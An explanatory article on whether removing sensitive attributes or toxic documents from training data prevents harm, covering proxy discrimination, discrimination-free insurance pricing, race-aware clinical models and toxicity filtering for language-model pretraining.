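# When removing sensitive content from training makes a model worse at handling it

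## What it means to keep a model ignorant

A machine-learning model gets its abilities from data, so developers who worry about what it might do with a certain kind of information often leave that information out. A bank may build its credit-scoring model without a column for the applicant's race, usually to make the model fairer. A company that builds a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may delete abusive or dangerous web pages before training, usually to make the model safer. The reasoning in both cases is roughly that a model cannot misuse information it never learned.

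Whether that reasoning holds depends on how each kind of model learns, and on what exactly the developer takes away.

### Leaving out a column

A scoring model estimates an uncertain outcome from recorded facts. For example, a lender may use an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate whether the applicant will repay a loan. Statisticians call the recorded facts features and write them X; they write the outcome Y. The training data are past cases in which both are known. In the lender's case, they can be arranged in a table with a row for each earlier borrower, a column for each feature, and a last column for whether that person repaid.

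A learning algorithm then looks for a function that turns features into a good estimate of the outcome. Least squares, for example, picks the score r that minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ(r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², over the past cases. With unlimited data, the best score would be r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with exactly those features for whom the outcome occurred. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares this ideal score to a lookup table. In a model of diabetes risk, the entry for a height of 176 cm and a weight of 68 kg would be the rate of diabetes among people of that height and weight. Real data never fill the whole table, so the algorithm has to approximate. Finally, the lender chooses a threshold and approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above it.

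*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes the "trainer", a program that learns from past cases, from the "screener", the program it produces to score new applicants. A developer could withhold race from the screener alone or from both programs. The rule known as fairness through unawareness requires withholding it from both. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, a predictor satisfies the rule if the protected attribute is absent from its inputs at training and at prediction. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A model is called aware if it takes the attribute as an input and unaware if it doesn't.

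In American consumer lending, the law requires this omission. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, now administers the rules under the Act. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids creditors to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", with narrow exceptions.

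Until 2026 the regulation also recognised an "effects test", which let plaintiffs challenge a neutral-looking policy because it disproportionately burdened one group. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the test on the ground that the Act does not authorise it. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the employment and housing statutes but has never decided whether the credit statute allows them. For now, the federal credit rules depend on what a lender considered and intended, and much less on how the resulting scores differ between groups. This makes it more important to know what an unaware model can still do.

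Deleting a column is precise. The lender knows which column holds race and can remove all of it while keeping every borrower's address, income and repayment record.

### Leaving out documents

Language models learn in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model reads enormous quantities of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and its general command of language. A shorter stage, which some developers call mid-training, continues the prediction task on more carefully chosen material, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the same model.

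Pretraining alone produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, calls a "base model". It continues text fluently but hasn't yet been taught to behave as an assistant. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones, as judged by human preferences or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to turn down some requests.

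*Controllable AI* (2026) states the common view that supervised fine-tuning mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has. If so, a gap in the pretraining data will be hard to close in post-training. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use.

Developers who want a safer model can act during pretraining or after it, and many do both. The developers of Beam, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), removed sexually explicit material and sensitive personal information from the pretraining corpus. They then trained one copy of the pretrained model for capability and another for safety, and merged the abilities of the two.

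Filtering documents is much less precise than deleting a column. A web page that contains a slur may also contain a court judgment or a recipe, and the filter removes both along with the slur. A web corpus also has no column marking pages as toxic, so somebody has to guess which ones are.

### Word lists and classifiers

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the developers' methods for limiting harmful content into eight kinds. Some developers pick trustworthy sources instead of removing bad ones, while others block whole websites by address or have people vet the material. For ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, they found no mention of a filter against harmful content, so outsiders often cannot tell what a well-known model's training data lacked.

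Developers mostly filter out toxic text with classifiers or with rules such as word lists, and they usually do this late. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical order in which developers remove low-quality pages first, then duplicates, then toxic text.

A word list is the simpler tool. It flags any sentence or document that contains a listed term, takes little compute, and is easy to inspect. The Shutterstock lexicon, a widely used list of sexual vocabulary, was used to clean C4, the corpus behind Google's T5 model. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a list gives a yes-or-no result regardless of context.

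A classifier is the same kind of scoring model as the lender's. It uses features of a text to predict whether people would judge it toxic, based on their judgements of similar texts. The best-known one in this literature is Perspective, a commercial service trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its developers define a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. They calibrated the score so that it can be read as a probability, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) counted a prompt as toxic when its score exceeded 0.5.

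Researchers set that cut-off differently. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to detoxify language models, used 0.25 on another classifier, Detoxify, for its classifier-filtering baseline. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model, trained classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. A fixed percentage removes the same share of documents however toxic the corpus is. In most studies, then, "toxic" means scoring above a chosen cut-off on a particular classifier. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but also removes more harmless text.

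The two tools can also be combined. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for knowledge related to biological weapons, first screened every document against a list of blocked terms. Only documents with two or more hits went on to a classifier, which could assess the text as a whole. Because most documents never reached the classifier, it used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

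*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that similar classifiers are used in finished products to check what users type and what the model writes back. Blocking a message this way leaves the model unchanged, whereas filtering the training data changes what it learns.

A developer who uses a classifier to keep toxic text out of a large model's training data relies on a smaller model trained on a lot of that kind of text. HateBERT, one of the filters in the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, is a language model that its makers trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

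### Three things a model can do with a slur

The same racial slur might appear in three places. A newspaper quotes it in a report on a councillor who resigned after saying it. A stranger posts it as an insult under someone's photograph. The person in the photograph copies the comment into a complaint to the site's moderators.

Only the stranger is using the word to attack anyone. The newspaper and the complainant are mentioning it. Philosophers of language have long distinguished between using a word and mentioning it, which means talking about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. People mention harmful language in journalism, legal documents, teaching, personal testimony and counterspeech, the paper's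 term for replies that challenge hateful posts. Online, writers often leave out the quotation marks that would show they are mentioning a word.

A word list that includes the slur removes all three texts. A classifier can in principle do better, but the complaint is hard to classify because it repeats the insult in full.

"Handling" these texts can mean at least three different abilities in a language model, and much confusion about filtering comes from treating them as one.

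The model may have to recognise that the stranger's comment is an attack and the news report is not, a task researchers call toxicity identification.

It may also produce toxic text of its own. For a standard test of this, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, gave language models the first half, and had Perspective score 25 continuations of each for toxicity. They recorded the score of the most toxic continuation and how often at least one of the 25 crossed the 0.5 threshold. The test measures only toxic generation, so a model could pass it without being able to identify which of the three texts above is abusive.

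The last ability is responding well. If the complainant asks a chatbot what to do, it should take the abuse seriously and explain how to report it. If the stranger asks it for a nastier version of the comment, it should refuse. A moderator might ask it whether the comment breaks the site's rules. The model has to recognise the insult in all three cases, but it never has to compose one. Post-training teaches the model how to respond, but it learns what the word means and how people use it largely from pretraining.

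Filters do not sort documents by the abilities a model learns from them. A page full of slurs may teach a model both how to write slurs and what a slur is.

### The argument for omission

Set out step by step, the case for keeping a model ignorant rests on three premises.

1. Removing the content leaves the model ignorant of it.
2. An ignorant model cannot do the harm.
3. The deployed model has no good use for the missing content.

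If the first two are true, removing the content prevents the harm, and if the third is also true, nothing that matters is lost.

People rarely state all three premises. The Stanford chapter describes a "folk theory" of fair machine learning: "If race is not an input, the model cannot discriminate on race." This goes straight from removing race as an input to the absence of discrimination, without examining premises 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues report a similar rationale for toxicity filtering, which is usually that a model will not generate toxic text if such text is removed from its pretraining data. That rationale doesn't address how well the model recognizes toxic text or responds to it.

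Premise 3 is sometimes explicit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* justifies removing some personal data partly by calling them "unnecessary for the training objective". Under American credit law, a lender may not consider race, but it may use age in a statistically sound scoring system if the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The rule-makers evidently thought that a lender could have a legitimate use for age, and they regulated the use instead of forbidding the input.

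Omitted attributes mainly test premise 1. The lender can delete the race column, but the remaining columns may contain proxies, features from which the model can in effect infer race. If they do, the model was never ignorant of race, so the case doesn't show what an ignorant model would do.

Premises 2 and 3 are harder to defend for toxicity filters. Here the model may really learn less about the content, as the developer intended, but it can do harm without that knowledge. A moderation system that fails to recognise the stranger's slur will leave it under the photograph, which is itself harmful. The model also still encounters the content after training. A lender can withhold race from the screener as well as from the trainer, but a chatbot's developer cannot stop users from typing the words that the filter took out. The model therefore has to handle the slur in the complainant's message.

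The argument for keeping a model ignorant is probably strongest for precise dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, because the harm depends more on the facts the model has than on how it tends to behave.

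## Why a model can discriminate by an attribute it never sees

Fairness through unawareness requires a lender to fit its score f(X) without the protected attribute S and to compute it only from the permitted features X. Two applicants with identical permitted features then get the same score, whatever their race or sex. This rules out direct discrimination, in which the attribute itself changes the score. But the rule doesn't limit how scores differ between people whose permitted features differ, and groups often differ in where they live, what they earn and what they buy.

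### Redundant encoding

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) made what has become the standard objection to deleting a sensitive attribute from the data, a rule they called "fairness through blindness". A company can defeat the rule by replacing an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. They called this redundant encoding, because the remaining columns also contain the information in the deleted one.

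Their main example was online advertising. A tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments by their browsing, location and shopping, and Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. After months or years of such tracking, a person's group may be embedded "holographically" in the history, meaning that the whole history reveals it even though no single entry does. Deleting the Facebook fields for a man's sex and whom he is interested in would almost surely not hide that he is gay. An informal study had already predicted which men were gay from the stated preferences of their male friends.

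Redundant encoding can be deliberate. The best-known case is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour. Redundant encoding can also happen without anyone intending or noticing it. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) gives the example of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which left out predominantly Black ZIP codes in some cities when it was introduced, but cautions that outsiders often do not know how such systems work.

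*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) called unawareness "ineffective" for the same reason. But this argument shows only that a model could recover the attribute. It is not yet clear why training a model only to predict repayment would lead it to do so.

### How group membership enters the score

The reason lies in the law of total expectation. Take all the people with features x and sort them by group. Their average outcome equals the average outcome of each group among them, weighted by that group's share:

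E[Y | x] = Σₛ E[Y | x, s] · P(s | x)

The left-hand side is the ideal score of an unaware model. On the right, E[Y | x, s] is what an aware model would predict for a member of group s with these features, and P(s | x) is the chance that someone with these features belongs to group s. The algorithm never has to calculate either quantity on the right, because the two sides are equal and any accurate model without S will approximate the left. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, build their analysis on this identity and stress that the inference takes place even if the insurer holds no data on the attribute.

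Suppose a lender's records show that 10% of borrowers in group A and 20% in group B defaulted. The lender is not allowed to use group membership and knows only which of two districts an applicant lives in. Each district has 1,000 people, and the district itself has no effect on repayment.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Members of group A | 900 | 200 |
| Members of group B | 100 | 800 |
| Unaware score (estimated chance of default) | 11% | 18% |

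The score for North is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%, and for South it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. Members of A mostly live in North, so their average score is about 12.3%, compared with about 17.2% for members of B. Deleting the column therefore reduces the gap between the groups only from 10 points in the aware model to almost 5 in the unaware one.

It has also moved some of the burden onto members of A in South, who get a score of 18% although the recorded rate for A is 10%. Members of B in North get 11%.

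The share of the gap that remains depends on how well the features separate the groups. If both districts were 55% A, the scores would be equal and the gap would disappear. If the districts were completely segregated, all 10 points would remain. When the outcome depends only on the group, as it does here, the remaining share equals the variance of P(A | x) across people divided by the variance of group membership, which is 0.1225 / 0.2475, or 49%. Adding a feature can raise that share but never lower it, so a lender who collects more data about each applicant tends to undo the deletion.

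A proxy does no harm of this kind if group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known. Scores computed with and without group membership are then the same, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) works through such a case and finds no indirect discrimination. The harm arises only when a feature reveals the group and there is also a difference in recorded outcomes that the features do not otherwise explain. The formula is the same whether that difference comes from people's circumstances or from prejudiced record-keeping.

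### Averaging the attribute out

Since the problem comes from the weights P(s | x), Lindholm and colleagues replace them with weights that do not depend on x. The simplest choice is each group's share of the whole population:

h(x) = Σₛ E[Y | x, s] · P(s)

In the example, 55% of all residents belong to A and 45% to B, so everyone's score in both North and South becomes 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 20% = 14.5%. To calculate this, the lender has to know E[Y | x, s], the default rate of each group in each district, and so must have recorded who belongs to which group. This breaks the rule of unawareness because the lender uses the attribute to build the model, even though the model scores new applicants without it.

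When the district is the only feature and has no effect of its own on defaults, the method gives the same result as ignoring it, but the method has an advantage when the district matters in its own right. Suppose a factory closure in South raises everyone's risk of default there by 4 percentage points, whichever group they belong to. The unaware scores are now 11% in North and 22% in South. Of that 11-point difference, 4 points reflect the closure and 7 reflect the districts' different mix of groups. Averaging with the fixed weights gives 14.5% in North and 18.5% in South, which keeps only the 4-point difference due to the closure.

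Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the same effect with invented health insurance data in which women file claims more often than men and most smokers are women.

| Expected claims per policy | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are women | 85% | 30% |
| Unaware price | 0.229 | 0.176 |
| Price with fixed weights | 0.200 | 0.184 |

An unaware insurer would conclude that smoking adds 0.053 claims per policy, but with the fixed weights it adds 0.016. Most of the effect the insurer attributed to smoking was due to being a woman, which it was not supposed to charge for.

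Lindholm and colleagues call the result a discrimination-free price, meaning only that the permitted features no longer stand in for the protected one. Groups can still pay different amounts on average if their permitted features differ. After the factory closes, the corrected scores average about 15.2% for A and 18.1% for B, because more members of B live in South. The formula also does not favour whichever group has suffered historically. If men had the higher claims and smoked more, it would lower what men pay.

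The corrected prices may also differ in total from the expected claims. In the insurance example they bring in 110.77 against expected claims of 112, so the insurer would lose money unless it adjusted the weights or raised all prices slightly. The totals match when the group and the other features have separate, additive effects, as in the factory example. The method also cannot produce a price for some features. If one permitted feature is a degree from a girls' college, no data exist on what a man with that degree would cost to insure.

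Collecting the attribute is a harder problem in practice, since customers may not want to disclose their ethnicity and insurers may not be allowed to ask. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that needs the attribute for only some customers. The network uses the permitted features to predict a separate price for each group, estimates the missing group memberships as a second task, and then averages the prices. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with complete information, and much better than a network trained only on customers whose attribute was known. This approach reduces the sensitive data an insurer has to hold but does not eliminate it.

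### How well ordinary data reveal the attribute

How much this matters outside invented examples depends on how well real features predict race, sex or age. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured this on data sets that fairness researchers commonly use. For each data set, they trained a classifier ten times to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. They reported its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

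They then tested how an unaware model uses that information by adding bias to the training data. They relabelled every favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group, such as a high income or a repaid loan, as unfavourable. They trained models on these data without the protected attribute and tested them on unaltered data. To measure unfairness, they compared the groups by the share of people with favourable outcomes whom the model classified correctly.

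| Data | Attribute | AUC for guessing it | Gap before relabelling | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 48 points |
| Crime rates of US communities | Ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 67 |
| Census incomes | Sex | 0.93 | 8 | 55 |
| German credit records | Age (25 or under) | 0.79 | 7 | 25 |
| US criminal defendants (COMPAS) | Race | 0.69 | 17 | 15 |
| US employment records | Ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 9 |

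The models had no column for sex, yet on the census data they learned to rate women lower, which they could only have done through the other features. Where those features revealed little about the group, as in the COMPAS data, the models could not apply the planted prejudice to that group alone and became less likely to predict a favourable outcome for anyone. The total-expectation formula predicts this. Because the researchers planted the prejudice themselves, the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation would be.

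Relabelling every favourable case is extreme, but relabelling one in five still raised the census gap from 8 points to 21. The German credit figures are noisy, with a standard deviation of 13 points on the initial gap. The datasets are also research benchmarks, and a working lender's files could reveal more or less than they do.

According to City, University of London's *insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023), Lindholm and colleagues found in a real motor insurance portfolio that standard pricing models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on the price.

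### Why deleting the proxies is not enough

A lender who finds that the district reveals race might delete the district too. In the original two-district example, this removes the disparity completely, and everyone gets 14.5%. It also helped in experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. They removed the feature most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, retrained, and repeated this until they could no longer guess the attribute better than chance. As the AUC for guessing the attribute fell, the planted prejudice had less effect on the gap. Removing strong proxies can reduce harm, but it has serious weaknesses as a general method.

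One reason is that a combination of features can reveal a person's group even when no single feature does. Suppose half of each group answers yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, but members of A always give the same answer to both, while members of B always give different answers. Neither question correlates with group, so a lender who checks the columns one at a time will keep both, even though together they identify everyone's group with certainty. Real data usually don't separate groups this cleanly, but *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes the same danger in lending, where non-linear combinations of permitted features can end up "de-anonymizing" group identity. Flexible models are good at finding such combinations, which is much of the reason people use them.

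Another weakness of deleting proxies is that many are also legitimate predictors. Lindholm and colleagues give two examples from insurance. A customer's native language may be closely tied to ethnicity but have little bearing on claims, so removing it would barely reduce accuracy. Diabetes is also more common in some ethnic groups, but it directly affects the cost of health insurance. They would keep diabetes in the model and remove only its role as a proxy for ethnicity, which deletion cannot do. In the factory example, deleting the district gives everyone a score of 16.5% and loses the real 4-point difference between North and South.

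American lending law has never settled which features count as proxies for a protected class. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) points out that a broad definition would cover any feature with a statistical relation to a protected class, but that the history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its enforcement generally supports the use of such features. The paper also quotes a narrower test, under which a feature is illegitimate if it still correlates with race after accounting for the borrower's fundamental credit risk. This test is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because the lender can't observe fundamental risk and needs a scoring model to estimate it.

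Better statistics would not necessarily settle the matter either. Hardt and colleagues compare two situations. In one, the most accurate score adds a sound predictor, such as an applicant's financial activity, to a surrogate for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, the score is the applicant's income, which determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. Most people would object to the first score and might accept the second. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, group membership and scores have the same joint distribution in both situations. An auditor who has only those data cannot tell the two apart, however many cases there are. Deciding whether a feature is a proxy that should be removed requires knowing what it means and how it affects the outcome.

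### Fairness towards a guess

Organisations that lack data on a protected attribute often estimate it from other information that correlates with it. The same correlations let a model discriminate by an attribute it never sees. A common method in American finance is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and location into a probability for each racial group. The fintech lender in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used it to estimate applicants' race for an audit whose data included 125,345 loan applications, and estimated their sex from their first names.

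However, measuring disparity with guessed attributes can be badly misleading. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) guessed the race of defendants in the COMPAS data from their surnames. The models they tested showed a disparity of about 0.02 when measured by guessed race, but above 0.10 when measured by actual race. The guesses also reversed the ranking of two kinds of model, so an auditor relying on them would have picked the less fair one.

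Zhu and colleagues bound the error in a simple case, where there are two groups and the guesser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions within each true group. The measured gap is then wrong by at most the true gap multiplied by the sum of two error rates, one for each guessed group. If the true gap is 10 points and 20% of the people in each guessed group really belong to the other, the audit can miss 4 of the 10 points. This means the error is largest when the model is most unfair. Zhu and colleagues also show how to correct for it with three imperfect guessers, by using their agreements and disagreements to estimate how often each is wrong.

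A developer might go further and force the model's scores to be equally distributed across the guessed groups. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) show that this does not guarantee equal distributions across the true groups. They describe the result as something like folklore, but they could find no published proof, so they prove it with a counterexample.

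In the counterexample, two groups of equal size have a single feature x between 0 and 1, which is also the outcome to predict. In the first group, 80% of people are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the other 20% between 0.75 and 1. In the second group, 60% are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.75 and the other 40% between 0.75 and 1. The best guess from x puts everyone up to 0.5 in the first group and everyone else in the second. To equalise the guessed groups' scores while losing as little accuracy as possible, the developer adds 0.3 to each score in the guessed first group and subtracts 0.2 from each score in the guessed second group. Both guessed groups then have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8.

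The true groups' scores still differ after the correction. A lender who approved everybody above 0.55, the midpoint of the score range, would accept half of each guessed group, so an audit by guessed group would show no disparity. But the lender would accept 60% of the first true group and 40% of the second. This happens because the guesser's mistakes are not random. The members of the first group whom it misclassifies all have high values of x, and they remain near the top after the correction.

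An aware model can also fail when it receives a guess in place of the true attribute. In a second counterexample, a model that is perfectly fair when given the true attribute puts half of each group in the upper half of its scores. When given the best guess instead, it puts 25% of one group there and 50% of the other. Neither example proves that guesses are always useless, and the problem disappears as the guesses approach perfect accuracy. On real data sets, though, Generali Lince and colleagues found that substituting a guess gave a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than methods designed for the purpose.

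Their own method, FAUST, estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group instead of rounding the guess to a yes or no. It then adjusts the person's score using both that probability and the original prediction. The finished model can score someone new without the attribute, but the developer can estimate those probabilities only with data that includes it.

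## When using the attribute makes decisions fairer, and when blindness works

Redundant encoding undermines an unaware model because the permitted features reveal the attribute. Unawareness can also fail when the model cannot tell the groups apart. The same recorded fact sometimes means different things in different groups, but the model has to treat it the same way for everybody. It then misjudges some people, and the developer may be able to correct this only by letting the model use the attribute.

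### A family history that predicts less for some patients

Doctors often screen people earlier for colorectal cancer if a close relative has had it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested how well a reported family history predicts the disease, using data on 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often over ten years (1.5% vs. 1.3%), but fewer of them reported an affected relative (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more said they did not know their family history.

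A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants. Zink and colleagues think poor records explain an important part of this difference. If a Black patient's file shows no family history, the clinician may not have asked or the patient may not have known, so the blank is less reassuring than it would be for a White patient.

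They then fitted two models to the same data, one blind to race and one aware of it. Leaving out the features they share, such as age and smoking, the aware model has the form

log-odds of cancer = a + b·F + c·B + d·F·B

where F is 1 for people with a reported family history and B is 1 for Black participants. The blind model lacks the last two terms, so b has to serve both groups. It came out at 26% higher odds for anyone with a family history, which is too little for White participants and too much for Black ones. In the aware model, a family history multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants and by 1.80 × 0.56, or about 1, for Black participants. Black participants without a reported family history had 38% higher odds than comparable White participants.

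The blind model therefore underestimated the risk of Black participants. They made up 66% of the half of the sample it ranked as most at risk, less than their share of the whole sample, even though they got the cancer more often. With the aware model, they made up 74%. The AUC, a measure of overall accuracy, rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. A developer who looked only at that figure would see little reason to include race, even though including it would change who gets invited for screening.

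Adding race as one more predictor may not be enough. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* fitted separate models for African American and European American patients, which shared only two predictors, age and years of smoking. In the combined model, race by itself had no clear effect. Some of the difference may be chance, since automatic selection of predictors is unstable, and all three models explained very little of the variation in who had the disease.

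### When awareness moves the errors around

Another study of colorectal cancer, *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, was less favourable to race-aware models. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) followed 4,230 patients in southern California whose tumours had been removed. They predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, using models with and without race and ethnicity as inputs, and treated a predicted risk above 5% as a reason for closer follow-up.

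| Patients | Missed recurrences, without race | Missed recurrences, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Including race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group and increased them among White patients, so the overall rate stayed almost the same (7.2% and 7.3%). It also gave minority patients many more false alarms. Khor and colleagues combined the two kinds of error into a standard measure of net benefit, which at this cut-off counts one missed recurrence as heavily as 19 false alarms. By this measure, the model that included race was better for Asian and Hispanic patients and worse for White and Black patients. The groups were small and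 the margins of error were wide, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size.

The researchers also trained a separate model for each group. These models ranked patients less accurately in all four groups, even though they could capture every difference in what the features mean. The smallest group had 490 patients, probably too few to estimate a separate weight for each feature. A model that uses the attribute needs enough data on each group to learn how it differs, and minority groups often have the least data.

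*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports a similar trade-off. When the model included race and ethnicity, its predicted risks matched the observed risks in every group. Compared with the model that left them out, it flagged more of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who did.

### The same score at different levels of risk

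In criminal justice, the attribute at issue is often sex. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, gives a score from 1 to 10 that doesn't take sex into account. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) compared these scores with whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. Of those who scored seven, about 55% of the women and 65% of the men did. Across the whole scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

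Suppose a judge detains everyone who scores six or more. Women with a seven go to jail, while men with a five, who are just as likely to reoffend, go home. By using the same cut-off for everyone, the judge holds women to a stricter standard.

The exact percentages are uncertain. ProPublica's Broward data included 1,395 women and 5,819 men, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that kept too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting it leaves 1,213 women and 5,003 men. But studies in other jurisdictions have also found that women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that it promotes accuracy.

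Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general version of the point. Suppose people with the same risk given the permitted features have different risks given everything known about them, including the protected attribute. A rule based only on the permitted features will then put some people near the cut-off on the wrong side of it. In their diabetes example, Asian patients have the disease more often than White patients of the same age and weight. A race-blind rule that screens everyone above a 1.5% risk in effect screens White patients above about 1% and Asian patients above about 3%. However, they add that the total loss from blindness can be smaller than one might expect, since it depends on how many people are close to the cut-off and how serious the mistakes are.

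A feature may also mean something different for one group because it was recorded unfairly. In the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine a Black and a White defendant who have sold drugs equally often. The Black defendant probably has more arrests, because American police arrest Black drug offenders at higher rates, so a blind model rates him as riskier. An aware model could learn to give drug arrests less weight for Black defendants, provided the outcome it learns to predict is itself accurate.

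### Choosing within a group

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a decision-maker who cares about fairness should start from the most accurate predictions available, which may use race, and then change how they use those predictions, perhaps by setting a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group. They argue against keeping the predictions blind to race and making such adjustments afterwards.

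In an invented example, applicants from group A can afford coaching for a college's entrance test, so the test is less informative about them than about other applicants. Group A makes up four fifths of the applicants with each kind of record.

| Chance of graduating | High test score, low grades | Low test score, high grades |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 80% |
| Group B | 80% | 60% |
| Blind prediction | 64% | 76% |

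The blind model ranks high grades above high test scores for everyone, which is right for group A but wrong for group B. A college that used this model to fill a place set aside for a member of B would admit the applicant with a 60% chance of graduating and reject the one with an 80% chance. Lowering the admission threshold for B admits more people from that group, but still in the wrong order. An aware model lets the college admit the same number of students from B and choose the ones most likely to graduate.

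Kleinberg and colleagues tested this on a national survey that followed American pupils who were in eighth grade in 1988. They predicted how students would do at college, with and without race among the inputs, and simulated whom a college would admit. Including race could both improve the academic results of the admitted class and increase the number of Black students in it. This is a strong result because the two goals usually compete, but the researchers didn't test it in a real admissions round.

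*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) found that removing race also made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. The study trained ranking models repeatedly on random resamples of the same applicants and checked how stable each person's rank was. Under any given policy, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth.

Stricter kinds of blindness can do much more harm. Some researchers have proposed that applicants should get the same decision they would have received if they had been born into another race, with whatever schooling and test scores would have followed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants for 250,000 places under this rule. The only policies that satisfied it gave every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. Other policies produced a class that was better prepared and more diverse.

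### What an organisation cannot see about itself

A lender that doesn't record race also cannot find out whether its decisions differ by race. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, half of them from each group. It may have approved 350 from each, or 450 from one and 250 from the other, and its files look the same either way. The simplest measure of disparity is the difference

P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)

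and the lender can't calculate either term without knowing who belongs to A and who to B. Comparing error rates takes still more information, because the lender also has to know which applicants in each group would have repaid. It could guess the attribute from names and addresses, but such guesses can badly understate a disparity.

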